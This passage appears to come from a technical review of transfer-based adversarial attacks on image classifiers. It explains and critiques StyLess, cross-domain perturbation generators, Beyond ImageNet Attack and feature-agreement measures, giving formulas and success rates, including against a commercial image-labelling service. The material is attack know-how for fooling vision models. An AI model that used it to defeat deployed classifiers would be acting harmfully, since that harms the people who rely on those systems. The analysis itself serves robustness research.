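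These observations don't all favour the gradient explanation. BSR transfers much better than Admix in the benchmark, although its copies seem to shift the surrogate's focus away from the object more often. CWT's results suggest that an attack does even better if the surrogate stays focused on the object. But a heatmap doesn't show whether the surrogate gave the right label, and a few example images can't show how often each pattern occurs.

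### StyLess

STM aims to make the attack generalise by using gradients from many domains. *StyLess* instead assumes that a surrogate's style features are unreliable, so an attack that exploits them will transfer badly. In practice, both methods average gradients over random styles, but StyLess changes the style inside the network and never produces a stylized picture.

It splits the surrogate into an early part and a late part and inserts a normalisation layer between them. As in AdaIN, this layer gives every channel of the feature map a new mean and standard deviation:

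$$\mu = \beta\big(\lambda\mu_x + (1-\lambda)\mu_s\big), \qquad \sigma = \gamma\big(\lambda\sigma_x + (1-\lambda)\sigma_s\big).$$

Here $\mu_x$ and $\sigma_x$ come from the image under attack, and $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ come from a randomly chosen style image. The mixing weight $\lambda$ is drawn at random between 0 and 0.2, so most of the style comes from the style image. The factors $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are drawn at random between 0 and 2, separately for each channel. Suppose a channel has mean 4 and standard deviation 2 in the image under attack, and mean 10 and standard deviation 3 in the style image. With $\lambda = 0.1$, $\beta = 1.5$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, its new mean is 14.1 and its new standard deviation is 1.45.

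Each draw produces a slightly different surrogate. The attack keeps that surrogate only if it labels the clean image correctly or the same way the unaltered surrogate does, and otherwise draws again. At every step, the attack adds the gradients of ten kept surrogates to the gradient of the unaltered one.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, StyLess raised the momentum attack's success rate against Inception-v3 from 59.2% to 78.9%, and its average success rate against three adversarially trained networks from 27.2% to 40.2%. When added to a stronger combination of attacks, StyLess changed the top label from Google's commercial image-labelling service for 85.2% of images, compared with 75.6% without it. But the plain momentum attack uses one gradient per step and StyLess uses eleven, so a fair control would average eleven gradients from copies with the same style.

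The argument for the premise is also weaker than these results. During an ordinary attack, the unaltered surrogate's loss rises much faster than the losses of the stylized ones, and the paper takes this as a sign that the attack increasingly exploits the surrogate's own style. But the attack optimises only the unaltered surrogate's loss, so that loss should rise faster than almost any other network's, whether or not style is the cause.

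One ablation comes closer to supporting the gradient explanation than anything in the benchmark. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, attack success dropped sharply once stronger style changes pushed the loss on clean images above a certain level. The paper attributes this drop to bad gradients from surrogates that the style changes had corrupted too much. Ge and colleagues used a different method to reach nearly the same claim about stylized copies.

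This evidence is still indirect, because the experiment measured the loss and the success rate but not the direction of the gradients. Stronger style changes also make the altered surrogate less like the original network, and perhaps less like the victims, in ways unrelated to its labels. Running StyLess with and without the label check, at the same style strength, would separate these effects better.

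Another ablation suggests how style changes could help without involving labels. Changing the standard deviations alone raised ResNet-50's average attack success by about five points, while changing the means alone did almost nothing. The new standard deviation multiplies each channel's contribution to the gradient passing through the inserted layer, but the new mean has no effect on that layer's gradient calculation. Random standard deviations therefore strengthen some channels in the gradient and weaken others. This may stop the attack from relying too heavily on a few channels that matter only to the surrogate.

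Changing style in the early layers usually worked best, and changing it in the last few layers worked worst.

### Attacks that cross domains

The generator in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* learns to alter images from one domain and then attacks photographs from another. A pretrained classifier guides its training. For each training image, the generator produces an altered version, and its weights change so as to increase the loss

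$$-\log\frac{e^{a'_y-a_y}}{\sum_k e^{a'_k-a_k}},$$

where $a_k$ is the classifier's score for class $k$ on the original and $a'_k$ its score on the altered image. Because the formula uses the difference between the two scores, it rewards the generator for changing the classifier's answer, not just for producing an image that the classifier scores badly.

One attack trained a generator on paintings, using an ImageNet-trained ResNet-152 as the surrogate. On ImageNet photographs, the generator's perturbations changed VGG-16's predictions 87.0% of the time and DenseNet-121's 75.2% of the time. Training with ordinary cross-entropy instead of the attack's special loss still gave rates of 79.2% and 66.5%, so most of the success didn't depend on that loss. The features the ResNet detects in paintings must therefore overlap considerably with those other ImageNet networks use in photographs.

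In a harder test, the guiding classifier was trained on chest X-rays. The table shows how often the resulting changes altered ResNet-50's prediction for an ImageNet photograph. Each pixel could change by up to 16 on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Generator's training images | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| None (random noise) | 25.8% |
| Chest X-rays | 34.5% |
| Paintings | 47.5% |
| Comics | 51.8% |

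Comics had twice the effect of random noise, even though a classifier of chest X-rays has no suitable label for a comic. Very different networks evidently use some of the same visual features. If the X-ray classifier started from ImageNet weights, as medical networks often do, it may have inherited some of these features.

The training images had no labels, so $y$ was the class that the guiding classifier predicted. If the classifier took a painting for a quilt, the generator learned to lower the score for "quilt". In STM, the attacker keeps the label "king penguin" for a misread copy even though the surrogate gives "quilt" a higher score. The generators therefore show that gradients from an unfamiliar domain can be useful, but they don't test whether a mismatch between label and prediction makes gradients poor.

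In *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a generator on ImageNet and used it to attack classifiers for other tasks. The generator learned to alter images to minimize the cosine similarity between their features and those of the originals in a middle layer of an ImageNet network. They didn't use class labels because they expected a loss based on class scores to tie the attack too closely to ImageNet.

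One version also changes the brightness and contrast of the training images at random, reducing contrast to about 30% of normal on average, to imitate data from other domains. The methods beat earlier attacks by up to 7.7 points on average in broad tasks, such as recognising house numbers, and by up to 25.9 points in telling apart bird species or models of car and aircraft. Most of these tasks use photographs, so the results mainly show that features transfer to new classes and image statistics, and they provide little evidence about drawings.

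A loss of this kind could help test the gradient explanation. If an attacker applied it to stylized copies, the surrogate's label would no longer affect the gradient. If misclassified copies then helped the attack as much as correctly classified ones, the class scores would be the likely source of STM's problem. If they still helped less, the likely cause would be damage to the features from the style itself.

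### Measuring agreement between networks

The benchmark results are good evidence that the direction of the surrogate's gradient matters. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients better follow the way images become more or less typical of their class. It averages 86.4%, second only to OPS, without transforming the image. The model-alignment method, which adjusts a surrogate to agree with another network, averages 66.1%. Neither method involves misread copies, so both support the general idea behind the gradient explanation more than its specific claim.

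Liu, Ye and colleagues measured something closer to agreement under transformation. They made 21 transformed copies of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and fed them to the early layers of ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. If $h(x)$ is a network's early response to the original and $h(T_i(x))$ its response to copy $i$, the effect of the transformation is

$$\Delta_i = h(T_i(x)) - h(x).$$

They then computed the distance between every pair of these effects within each network. On their scale, 0 means two copies changed the response identically, and 2 means they caused unrelated changes of typical size. The gap between the networks is the average difference between their distances for the same pair of copies. A small gap means copies with similar effects on one network also have similar effects on the other.

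The table shows the gap and the correlation between the two sets of distances for four attacks, along with each attack's average success on ten unseen victims with ResNet-18 as the surrogate. DeCoWA warps the image elastically, and FRO, which Liu, Ye and colleagues designed, stretches parts of the image and tilts it in perspective. The study covers two more attacks but gives conflicting success rates for them.

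| Attack | Gap | Correlation | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRO | 0.055 | 0.92 | 88.7% |
| SIA | 0.116 | 0.80 | 78.5% |
| OPS | 0.126 | 0.93 | 80.6% |
| DeCoWA | 0.193 | 0.87 | 78.0% |

FRO has the smallest gap and the highest success rate, and DeCoWA has the largest gap and the lowest success rate. But OPS succeeds more often than SIA despite a slightly larger gap, so the gap is at best a rough guide, and four attacks are too few to establish a relationship. Liu, Ye and colleagues say that agreement isn't enough for good transfer, because copies that barely change the response would agree well but add no variety.

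Their measure also covers only the early layers, well before the final classification in either network. Neither their study nor the benchmark measures how often the surrogate labels the transformed copies correctly, or the angle between its gradients and the victim's. Liu, Ye and colleagues didn't include STM either, so it is unknown whether stylized copies affect different networks in similar ways.
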